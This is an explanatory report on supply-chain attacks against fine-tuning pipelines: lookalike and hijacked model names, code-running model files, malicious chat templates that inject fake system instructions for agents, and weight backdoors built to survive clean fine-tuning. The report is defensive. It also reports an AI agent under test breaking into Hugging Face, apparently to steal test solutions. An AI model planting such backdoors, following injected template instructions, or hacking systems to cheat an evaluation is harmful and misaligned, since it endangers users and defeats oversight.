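# Tampered checkpoints, poisoned data and malicious settings in fine-tuning, and what signing and attestation would need to cover

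## What goes into a fine-tuning job and what is taken on trust

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Few organisations can afford to train such a model from scratch, so most fine-tune a published one, which means they continue its training on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task or domain. Fine-tuning starts from a base checkpoint, which contains the existing model's saved weights and the files that accompany them. Teams usually download the checkpoint from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or NVIDIA NGC that hosts models and datasets.

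A team that fine-tunes a model makes only part of it. The weights come from a publisher, and often some of the data and most of the code come from other people. Any of these suppliers can alter the finished model, by mistake or on purpose, and the team rarely gets proof of what it received.

### One job, from download to deployment

Suppose a hospital group wants to turn free-text clinical notes into structured summaries of diagnoses, medication and allergies. Its engineers pick an open model with 7 billion parameters (weights), which take up about 14 GB at two bytes each. They choose it because it fits on the hospital's own hardware, so the notes never have to leave the building once the model is in service.

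The team downloads the model by name. For training data, it has a few thousand of the hospital's notes, stripped of names, with summaries that clinicians wrote. Because this dataset is small, the team adds a public set of medical questions and answers from the hub. One engineer adapts a training script from a public code repository, installs the libraries it needs and picks the hyperparameters, which are settings set before training, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes over the data). The script runs for some hours on rented processors and saves its results to a storage bucket. The team tests the last version on notes it had held back, quantizes the weights (compresses them to a lower numerical precision) and copies the result to the server behind the records system.

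The finished model M′ is a function of five inputs:

M′ = F(M₀, D, h, c, s)

Here M₀ is the base checkpoint, D the dataset, h the hyperparameters, c the code and s the random seed, the number from which the program derives its supposedly random choices, including the order of the examples. The training recipe is everything that steers a run apart from weights and data, so it covers h, c and s. Inside F, one small step repeats thousands of times:

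θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

At each training step, the model with current weights θₜ processes a batch of examples Bₜ, the loss L measures how far the output is from the desired one, and the weights move a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This update depends on all five inputs. The initial weights come from M₀, the batches come from D in an order that depends on s, h includes the step size η, and the code defines L. (Practical optimisers also use running averages of past gradients, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Anyone who can change one of the five inputs can change M′, and there is no general method for working backwards from M′ to the inputs that produced it.

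The hospital can vouch only for its own notes. It takes the rest on trust, relying on a repository name, a dataset name, a library's version number and the cloud company's assurance about the machine. When Google announced the first stable release of an open-source library for signing models, it described the same division of labour across the industry. One team trains the foundation model, another fine-tunes it, the result goes into an application, and the files pass between stages through hubs.

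### The files in a model repository

A download by name brings a whole folder, and the weights are only one part of it.

| File | Contents | Part in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The parameters, often split over several files | Starting point of every update |
| Configuration | Number and width of layers, position encoding, dropout | Fixes the computation in which the weights take part |
| Tokenizer | Vocabulary and rules that cut text into numbered pieces | Decides which numbers the notes turn into |
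| Chat template | A short program that wraps messages in role markers | Shapes the training text whenever the script formats examples as conversations |
| Model code | Python files for architectures that the standard library lacks | Runs on the training machine with the job's permissions |
| Generation settings | Defaults for sampling text | None; they act at deployment |
| Model card | Description, licence, declared base and data | None directly, though people choose models by it |

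An engineer can open and read everything in that table except the weights, where reading the numbers reveals next to nothing about behaviour.

The folder can also change. Repositories on the hub are version-controlled with Git, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, so a download by name fetches the current version unless the team pins an older one. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed the hub for 17 weeks in 2025 and found substantive changes after release in 145,445 models, 8.0% of the total. Only 1,899 repositories used the metadata field that points users to a newer version. Two hospitals that download a model by the same name a month apart may therefore start from different files without knowing it.

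### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates all 7 billion weights and produces a complete new checkpoint. Its main demand is memory. Training with the common Adam optimiser takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter to hold copies of the weight, its gradient and the running averages, or about 112 GB for this model.

Many teams use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead, a method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It freezes the base weights and trains a small set of added ones, the adapter. For each weight matrix W that the engineer selects, the model then computes with

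W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is a small number such as 8 or 16, so B and A together have far fewer trainable parameters than W. The constant α scales BA when it is added to W. A usually starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

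A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in 7-billion-parameter models, holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together hold 131,072, less than 0.8% of that. An adapter for four such matrices in each of 32 layers takes up about 34 MB, compared with 14 GB for the base model.

Training an adapter leaves the base weights W unchanged, so whatever the publisher put into them is still in the weights the hospital deploys, and the adapter cancels it only if training happens to push that way. Merging the adapter into the base (computing W′ once and saving it) doesn't change this. Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove it either, since it starts from W and usually moves each weight only slightly. An adapter also can't work without its base, which its configuration file normally identifies by repository name, so whoever controls the files behind that name controls most of the deployed model.

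Chen and colleagues offer indirect evidence on how much of a base model's behaviour carries over after fine-tuning. They compared popular fine-tuned models with their bases on three benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 1. In the 16 pairs that used LoRA-type methods, the median change was zero for both hallucination and prompt injection, in which instructions planted in the input text take over the model's task. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful output, it was −0.04. In the 19 pairs that used full supervised fine-tuning, prompt injection success rose in every pair, by a median of 0.22. The models had different developers and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the method as the cause, and none of the tests looked for hidden behaviour. The results are nevertheless consistent with the formula.

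### Terms for attacks and for proof

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. For example, the clinical model summarises notes correctly unless the header names one particular clinic, in which case it leaves out drug allergies. Triggers need not be words. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list long text templates, topics, cues that work across languages and numerical vectors inside the model, and prefer to think of a trigger as a class of patterns.

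Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. If the model drops the allergies from 184 of 200 notes that carry the clinic's name, the rate is 92%. The rate covers only triggered inputs, so researchers also have to report accuracy on inputs without the trigger to show how well the backdoor is hidden. Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. An attacker can plant a backdoor this way or, for example, by editing the weights directly.

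The basic unit of proof is the digest, a short fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. Changing a single bit in the 14 GB of weights produces an entirely different 64-character SHA-256 digest. A manifest lists every file in a model or dataset with its digest. A signature proves cryptographically that the holder of a given key or identity approved exactly these bytes. If the publisher signs the manifest, the hospital can confirm that its download matches the release. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, such as the cloud company's statement that this adapter came from a run that started from that base and that dataset, each identified by digest. Provenance is the record of an artifact's origin, inputs and transformations, and attestations can make that record hard to forge.

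A valid signature shows that a file is the one its publisher released. Showing that the claimed base, data and recipe produced the model takes an attestation, plus some reason to believe the party that signed it, because a false statement can carry a valid signature. Neither a signature nor an attestation shows that the model behaves safely, and a model can become less safe without any attacker. Li and colleagues report from their own experiments that fine-tuning on purely benign examples can weaken a model's safety training. The hospital could therefore have a flawless record of every input and still deploy a model whose safety training has been weakened.

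### Four positions for an attacker

Somebody stands behind each input of F, and the attacks differ mainly in which input the attacker can reach.

The publisher of a base model controls M₀ and its tokenizer, template and code. A malicious publisher needs no access to the hospital or knowledge of its notes. A signature would not reveal the tampering, because the publisher itself released the tampered files. The publisher may not be the laboratory that trained the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, quantize and repackage the major base models. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and fine-tuning-ready builds, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the Hugging Face hub, according to Hugging Face's report on the first seven months of 2026, as quoted by Constellation Research. A team that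 starts from such a build has to trust both the laboratory and the maker of the build, however careful that maker is.

A data supplier can alter D, though usually only part of it, such as the public question set or the labels a contractor wrote. The attacker never touches the weights. The hospital trains the unwanted behaviour into the model itself, even though it runs the training honestly. Li and colleagues call this the most common assumption in the research literature.

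Someone who can edit the recipe or code can tamper with a fine-tuning job even when the base model and the data are both authentic. This person may be an employee, a maintainer of a library that the script imports, or the stranger who wrote the script. Of the three recipe inputs, code gives the widest scope for tampering, because it computes the loss and writes the final checkpoint, and could alter either.

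Someone with write access to storage can swap the base model after download, the dataset between cleaning and training, or the finished model between testing and deployment. Google's account of tampering includes swaps by an outsider who has compromised a company's internal infrastructure. Comparing digests just before each use exposes the swap, as long as the attacker cannot write to where the reference digests are stored. Google recommends verifying a model when it is uploaded to a hub, when a developer selects it for an application and when it is used in another training run. The recommendation depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy, which it isn't if an attacker can edit the training code.

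Li and colleagues classify attackers differently, by their access to training data, weights, adapter distribution or a hosted fine-tuning service, and largely leave out system-level supply-chain attacks. This classification suits a comparison of attack algorithms, but it accounts less well for the engineer with commit rights and the administrator of the storage bucket, who may well be the same person in a small hospital team.

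### The size of the reuse network

A poisoned base model is a greater concern because a single base can serve many users. On 25 June 2025, Chen and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face and found 540,838 dependency relations, in which one model derives from another. Fine-tuning, including adapters, accounted for 79% of the derived models, quantization for 19%, and merging (combining the weights of several models) for 2%. Models with at least one such relation made up 31% of the hub and 88% of its downloads.

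A few base models account for much of this dependence. Alibaba's small Qwen1.5-0.5B had 32,497 direct dependents. Derived models also become bases, and the longest chain ran to 40 steps, although its last model, judging by the name, was cut down to a single layer. Another of the ten longest chains, which starts from a clinical text model, is more relevant here because all 20 of its steps are fine-tuning. The average chain length of 6 should be read with some caution because every merge multiplies the paths through the network, and merging dominates almost half of the chains despite its small share of models. Most model families are shallow, and 80% have five members or fewer.

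The network is also larger than the count, which relies on what developers declare. When Chen and colleagues checked 378 widely downloaded text models by hand, they found that the declarations covered only 68.5% of the models derived from another model. Of the declarations that developers did make, 97.2% were correct.

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, about 76% more than the June 2025 total. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models alone, with 180 to 210 new repositories a day. Use remains concentrated in a few models. In its spring review of open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

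Training data is often undocumented. Of the 41 models in Chen and colleagues' sample that were declared as fine-tuned, 11 cited a dataset. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. A hospital choosing among them would have to take the publisher's word for what is in the base model's training data.

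## How tampered model files reach a pipeline

Hugging Face identifies each model by the publisher's account name and the model's own name, and the hospital's script relies on this identifier alone. An attacker can trick the engineer into using a similar name, take over a name that its owner has given up, or change the files behind a name that people already trust. An attacker with write access to the hospital's own storage can tamper with the files there without going through Hugging Face.

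### Lookalike names

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and masks personal data in text (The Hacker News, 2026). A hospital might well run such a tool over its notes before training. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious imitation under the account name Open-OSS, described in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026). The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added an instruction to download the repository and start a script. The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows this installed a program that stole saved passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, while on Linux and macOS the hidden step failed silently. Running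 the script would therefore have compromised an engineer's Windows laptop but not the hospital's Linux training server.

The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. The case shows how easily an attacker can fake the popularity that engineers often use as a sign of quality. Nobody has published a count of real victims.

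A campaign that began in September 2026 targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, according to the Russian-language news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). Together they had more than 32,000 downloads. One repository accounted for 28,412 of these and contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

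Pluto's researchers warn that the number of downloads doesn't equal the number of infected servers. They estimate that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, which suggests a modest number of infected machines, although the number depends on how long each one ran the miner.

### Abandoned names

An attacker can also take over an account name that once belonged to a genuine publisher. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how this works on Hugging Face. After a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the same account name and create a model with the same name as before. Every script that still contains the old name will then download the new owner's files.

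If the publisher deletes the account, scripts fail with a "not found" error until someone registers the name again, so users have a chance to notice. The danger is greater when the publisher first transfers its models to another account, for example after a company takeover. The hub then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so scripts keep working and their owners have no reason to update them. If the publisher later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's repository takes precedence over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

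Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI listed several Hugging Face models as verified for deployment even though their authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names, uploaded a model with a remote-access payload and deployed it through Vertex AI, which gave them access to the container that served the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, so customers of such platforms can receive a hijacked model without visiting Hugging Face. The researchers also found vulnerable models in the catalogue of Kaggle, a data science site, and thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register.

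Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google has since scanned daily for orphaned models and blocked their deployment. But that September, the two researchers wrote that the risk still existed. They reported demonstrations of the attack but no criminal use. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos of the software company Sonatype called the technique "repo-jacking by another name", because the attack is already known in other software ecosystems, some of which reserve abandoned names to prevent it.

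### Stolen accounts and unpinned downloads

An attacker who has a publisher's password, session cookie or write token can add files to the genuine repository, which keeps its real name, history and download count. Password stealers like the one in the fake Privacy Filter collect these credentials, and HiddenLayer warns that a stolen session cookie can bypass multi-factor authentication. The reports on the 2026 hub campaigns describe accounts that the attackers ran themselves, so for now this route is inferred more from attackers' ability to steal credentials than from a known case.

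An unpinned download carries any such change into the next training run. The engineer can prevent this by pinning the model to a specific commit, a saved state of the repository. Git computes the commit's identifier from the files and their history, so an attacker who registers an abandoned name can't reuse the old identifier for different files. The pinned download fails instead of silently delivering them. Pinning to a branch or a tag such as "v1.0" is weaker because the repository's owner can point it to a different commit.

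A malicious version may exist only briefly. The security company Zafran found a flaw in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image and video models. An attacker could exploit it by changing a repository's configuration between two download requests about 0.3 seconds apart. Even with so short a gap, Zafran noted, the owner of a popular repository could affect some users by publishing a malicious configuration and soon reverting it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. An engineer who checked the current version afterwards would find nothing wrong.

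Pinning does not help if the pinned file is already malicious, and it does not control what a script fetches from elsewhere. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter, for example, could replace the payload on the text-sharing site without changing the repository. Saraf and Balassiano therefore also advise teams to scan a model and then keep their own copy in storage they control.

### Conversions and "uncensored" variants

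Many users want versions of a model that its developer never released. Volunteers convert models to GGUF, a single-file format for running models on ordinary computers, or publish "uncensored" versions edited to no longer refuse requests. People looking for these versions expect to find them under unfamiliar accounts, so they are less likely to be suspicious of an unknown publisher. HiddenLayer traced six more repositories with almost the same malicious loader to another account. Five had GGUF in their names, and one of those five was also labelled uncensored.

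The security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 for the Malspark project. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious GGUF models from two attackers, with 2,428 downloads in total. The title overstates the finding because, as Düzgün acknowledges, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

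An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the five, both uncensored variants. It had appended a Windows remote-access program to each file after the last tensor (block of weights), where loading software never reads. At first nothing activated this program. On 26 November the account rewrote the chat templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Running the command would extract the program from the model file and start it. The models from the other account, timdedid, targeted coding agents. When a certain phrase appeared in a user's message, the template inserted a fake system instruction for the agent to download and run a script.

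*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the five models, but that a copy of one remained available on Ollama, another site that distributes models.

Five in 3.27 million is a low count, but it covers only GGUF files, which according to Faisal were present in 226,310 repositories, and it excludes everything Hugging Face had already removed. The findings matter less directly to a team that fine-tunes, because most training libraries start from ordinary weight files. However, as Düzgün points out, models in other formats carry the same kind of template in a separate file, so that part of the attack applies to them too.

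### Write access to internal storage

An attacker needs only write access to the storage bucket to swap a base model after it has been downloaded. Small teams often give a training job one credential for the whole bucket for convenience, since the job has to save its results there. Malicious code in that job can then overwrite the base model that the next job will use. Giving jobs read-only access to base models and datasets, and a separate location for results, prevents this and takes little effort.

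The software used to upload models can also expose them to tampering. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Google's Python toolkit for Vertex AI. If a user uploaded a model without specifying a storage bucket, the toolkit chose a predictable bucket name and didn't check who owned the bucket. An attacker could create a bucket with that name in advance, receive the victim's upload, replace the model and run code on the Google servers that deployed it. The attacker needed only an ordinary Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google has fixed the flaw in version 1.148.0 and that Unit 42 saw no attacks that used it.

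### Files that run code on loading

Most of the payloads described so far are ordinary programs, so the attacker must get the victim's machine to run them. The crudest way is to ask the user to start a script, but model repositories offer several others.

Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and older PyTorch weight files use it. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call functions, so a malicious file can run commands as soon as a program opens it. Rapid7, a security company, found pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that installed remote-access trojans. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* described a fake language model that consisted of a 10.2 KB pickle file with no weights. After three days on the hub, it had 108 downloads, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it, though some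 had not finished. By default, PyTorch 2.6 and later block the instructions that let a pickle file run commands.

Attackers can also get in through a repository's custom model code. The configuration file names the code, and the loading library runs it if the user has set trust_remote_code to true. Pluto's attacker relied entirely on this option and needed no software flaw. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same exposure on ModelScope and on another hub, OpenCSG.

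Leaving the option off has not always stopped a model from running code. In June 2026 Pluto disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for language models, that let a model's configuration file run code during a normal load even with the option set to false (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code*, 2026). The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x (Tarre, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, 2026). Zafran's research on Diffusers led to three more vulnerability listings of this kind. Diffusers checked for custom code at one stage and loaded it at another, so code that appeared only at the second stage escaped the check (The Hacker News, *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code*, 2026). Hugging Face fixed the Diffusers flaws in May with version 0.38.0.

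Chat templates are small programs too, though they normally run in a restricted engine. A malicious template can try to break out of the engine and execute commands on the machine. Transformers prevents this by running templates in a sandbox, but some servers don't. A malicious template can also just add text to the conversation, as the Mir2k and timdedid templates did. A sandbox can't prevent this, because adding text is what templates normally do. If the hospital formats its training examples with such a template, the added text can end up in the training data too.

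One attacker combined pickle files, custom code and a malicious template in a single repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the report by JFrog, a software supply-chain company. On 24 November 2026 a new account published a credential stealer disguised as a fine-tuned Llama model. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, had built, uploaded and tested it. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the payload on its own machine, which published its API key and database password.

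Five hours later the same account released a second model. It contained no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The stealer sent the data it stole to a Hugging Face repository, so a firewall that allows all traffic to the hub would not have stopped it. In April, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) had already described malware that stored stolen data in private datasets there. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from the hub but not write to it.

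### What safetensors fixes

Hugging Face developed the safetensors weight format to replace pickle. A file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is raw numbers. The loader copies these numbers into memory and has no instructions to execute. It also rejects a file whose listed tensors don't exactly fill the space after the header, Düzgün notes, so an attacker can't append a program as Mir2k did with GGUF.

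| Payload | When it takes effect | What safetensors changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a pickle file | When a program opens the weights | Removes them |
| Program appended after the weights | When something extracts and starts it | Loader rejects the file |
| Custom Python code | When the library builds the model | Nothing |
| Separate loader script | When the user starts it | Nothing |
| Chat template | When software formats a conversation | Nothing |
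| Altered weights | When the model processes text | Nothing |

Safetensors protects only the weights file, not the configuration, template or code in the same folder. It would have made no difference to JFrog's second model or to the most popular repository in Pluto's campaign, because neither contained any weights. It also doesn't show whether weights came from honest training or were chosen by an attacker, so a model that loads safely can still have a backdoor.

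### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Hub operators face the same problem when they process user uploads. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an attacker had entered its production systems through a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, one in a loader that accepted custom code and the other in the handling of templates in a dataset's configuration. This let the attacker run code on a processing server, take control of the underlying machine, collect credentials and move into several internal clusters.

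The attacker was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions, according to a company summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company's later technical timeline covers roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. On 12 July the agent's activity extended to source control, where a company stores its code, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows.

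No hosted model or dataset is known to have been altered. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the applications it hosts), and that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean. It did find unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. It later found no unauthorised commits in its software supply chain and no database writes from the machines it examined, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

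This evidence comes from the company's own investigation and covers the logs and machines it could examine. According to the same article, finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove that the attacker lacked write access. The apparent motive supports Hugging Face's account, since stealing test solutions doesn't require changing anyone's model. A team that recorded digests of its base model before 9 July can check for itself whether a fresh download still matches. A mismatch would be a reason to check the commit history but wouldn't prove tampering, because publishers often change their own files.

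### Malware and weight backdoors

The documented criminal cases involve malware, and none involves a backdoor in the weights. The attackers wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or control of a machine. The timdedid models come closest to having such a backdoor, because a trigger phrase activates their hidden behaviour. But that behaviour comes from the template, and replacing the template with a clean one removes it.

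Malware probably suits criminals better than a weight backdoor. They can profit from malware on any machine that loads the file, whereas an attacker with a backdoor has to wait for someone to deploy the model and then find a way to profit from its output. Malware is also easier for researchers to find. They discovered these cases through suspicious scripts, hidden data and contact with known malicious servers, and a weight backdoor leaves none of these traces. The known cases are therefore good evidence of what criminals currently prefer, but very weak evidence of how many models on the hub have altered weights. Every route in this section could deliver such a model as easily as a password stealer.

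## Hidden behaviour in base weights that survives fine-tuning or is switched on by it

Suppose the base model the hospital downloaded has a backdoor in its weights. The safetensors file loads without running any code, and the engineers fine-tune the model on clean clinical notes. This training changes the weights that store the backdoor, but does not always remove it. In published tests, clean fine-tuning has removed some backdoors completely and left others working on every triggered input.

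### Why clean training often leaves a backdoor in place

Clean training weakens a backdoor only as a side effect. A model that trains on a new task often gets worse at its old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and it can forget a backdoor in the same way. But the loss on a batch of clean notes measures how well the model summarises those notes. If none of them contains the trigger, no example pairs a triggered note with the right summary, so the update doesn't directly correct the backdoor.

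A short calculation gives the size of the side effect. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's answer to triggered inputs, and L_c the loss on clean data. One step of clean training changes the weights from θ to θ − η∇L_c, and to a first approximation the backdoor loss becomes

L_b(θ − η∇L_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η ∇L_b · ∇L_c

The product at the end is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, in which case the hospital's own training strengthens the backdoor. It is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, in which case the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If the product is zero, clean training does not change the backdoor.

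In a toy model with two weights, suppose the backdoor loss has gradient (1, 0) and the clean loss has gradient (−0.1, 2). One gradient step on the clean loss, with learning rate η, lowers that loss by about 4.01η and raises the backdoor loss by about 0.1η. The engineers see their model improve quickly, while the backdoor fades about forty times more slowly. A real model has billions of weights, which leaves far more room for the two gradients to be nearly perpendicular.

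A rare trigger word helps a backdoor survive fine-tuning. The model stores an embedding, a list of numbers, for each piece of its vocabulary, and that embedding gets little or no gradient while the word is absent from the training data. Attack success rates also hide gradual weakening of the backdoor, because a model that always picks the most probable output will still give the attacker's answer if that answer's probability has dropped from 99.9% to 60%.

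### Poisoned weights built to withstand fine-tuning

An attacker can also arrange the gradients in advance. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) worked out how to do this for language models in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, and recent attacks still use the same reasoning. They poisoned BERT, a small 2018 model that people fine-tune to classify text, so that a rare keyword would make it label a negative film review as positive or a toxic message as harmless.

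The attacker looks for weights that are malicious after the victim's training, which gives an objective with two levels:

θ_P = arg min L_P(FT(θ))

FT stands for the victim's whole fine-tuning run, which is itself a minimisation of the victim's loss. L_P measures how badly the backdoor works in the result. Solving this directly would mean repeating the victim's training at every step of the attacker's own. Kurita and colleagues therefore looked only at the victim's first step and minimised

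L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

The first term trains the backdoor into the model. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty that applies only when the two gradients conflict. The attacker doesn't have the victim's data, so they estimate L_FT using a public dataset for a similar task.

Their other technique replaces the keyword's embedding before the poisoning starts. The attacker finds ten words that strongly indicate the target class, such as words of praise in film reviews, and replaces the keyword's embedding with the average of theirs, so the model treats the keyword like strong praise. Fine-tuning barely changes this embedding because the keyword hardly ever occurs in ordinary text.

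Success was measured by the share of negative reviews that the keyword turned positive. When the attacker used long film reviews as stand-in data and the victim fine-tuned on short ones, ordinary poisoning achieved 14.5%, the gradient penalty 99.8% and both techniques together 100%. The penalty wasn't always necessary, since ordinary poisoning also reached 100% with restaurant or product reviews as stand-in data. Spam detection was harder to attack, and the combined method got only about 60% of spam past the filter. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signs of spam are too obvious for a keyword to outweigh easily.

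The victim's settings also mattered. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the combined method's success from 100% to 65.0%, while reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 left it at 99.7%. With both changes, success was between 50% and 63%, depending on the attacker's data. The learning rate had nearly all of the effect in these results, although Kurita and colleagues name both settings as factors. Under the changed settings, the gradient penalty on its own did worse than ordinary poisoning with two of the three stand-in datasets, perhaps because a calculation for one small step is less accurate for a run of large ones.

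One suggested countermeasure is to fine-tune with a learning rate close to the point where training becomes unstable. An unpoisoned model lost two points of accuracy under these harsher settings. The hospital would have to accept that loss, and the backdoor would still work about half the time.

### Recent measurements

Four recent studies repeated the test on modern language models, and their main results varied widely after clean supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers.

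| Study | Model | Victim's clean training | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, P-Trojan | Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B | 5,000 sentiment examples, then 5,000 maths and 467 code examples | 99–100% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | 1,000–5,000 tool-use samples, or clean web-browsing data | Above 90%, or 100% |
| Wen and colleagues, MetaBackdoor | Not stated | News classification, amount not stated | About 40% |
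| Zhan and colleagues, ordinary backdoor | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3,000 updates on 5,000 coding records | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, PersistBD | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | The same | 74% |

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Trojan, which searches for a trigger whose backdoor gradient already resembles the clean one. Kurita's team instead fixed the trigger and adjusted the weights. P-Trojan compares the gradients at the model's last layer, which takes far less computation than comparing them across billions of weights, and then poisons the model in the usual way. The model's task was to label film reviews, and it gave a fixed refusal instead of a label when a review contained the trigger.

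The victim first trained on clean examples of that same task and then on mathematics and programming. P-Trojan's attack success stayed at 99% or more in all three models. An ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger of rare words fell from 87% to 2% in the Llama model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it started at only 46% and disappeared. A trigger optimised for attack success without regard to the clean gradient started at 100% and ended between 15% and 29%. Comparing this trigger with P-Trojan's supports the gradient explanation because both worked perfectly at release.

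Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested whether backdoors survive further training on clean data in agents, models that act through tools such as a web browser or a company database. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent send confidential user information to the attacker's server. Half of the training samples used to create the backdoor were poisoned in the tool-use tests, and a quarter in the web-browsing tests. For tool use, the victim then trained the agent on 70 clean airline-booking examples plus between 930 and 4,930 general ones. For web browsing, the victim used the attacker's original dataset without the poison. The agents got better at their tasks at first, and the backdoor remained.

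The length of the input can also trigger a backdoor. A language model tracks the position of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used that information as the trigger in *MetaBackdoor*. When the user's message exceeded about 64 tokens, their model disclosed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before a conversation. At 67 tokens it did so every time, even with system prompts that were not in its training data.

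To check that length was the cause, Wen and colleagues renumbered the positions in short texts given to a Gemma-3-4B model with a similar backdoor, so that the words appeared further apart. When they tripled the distances, all of the short texts activated the backdoor. Adding blank tokens that the model ignored had no effect.

They then fine-tuned the prompt-leaking model to sort news articles by topic. The attack's success rate fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so an engineer checking only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect one.

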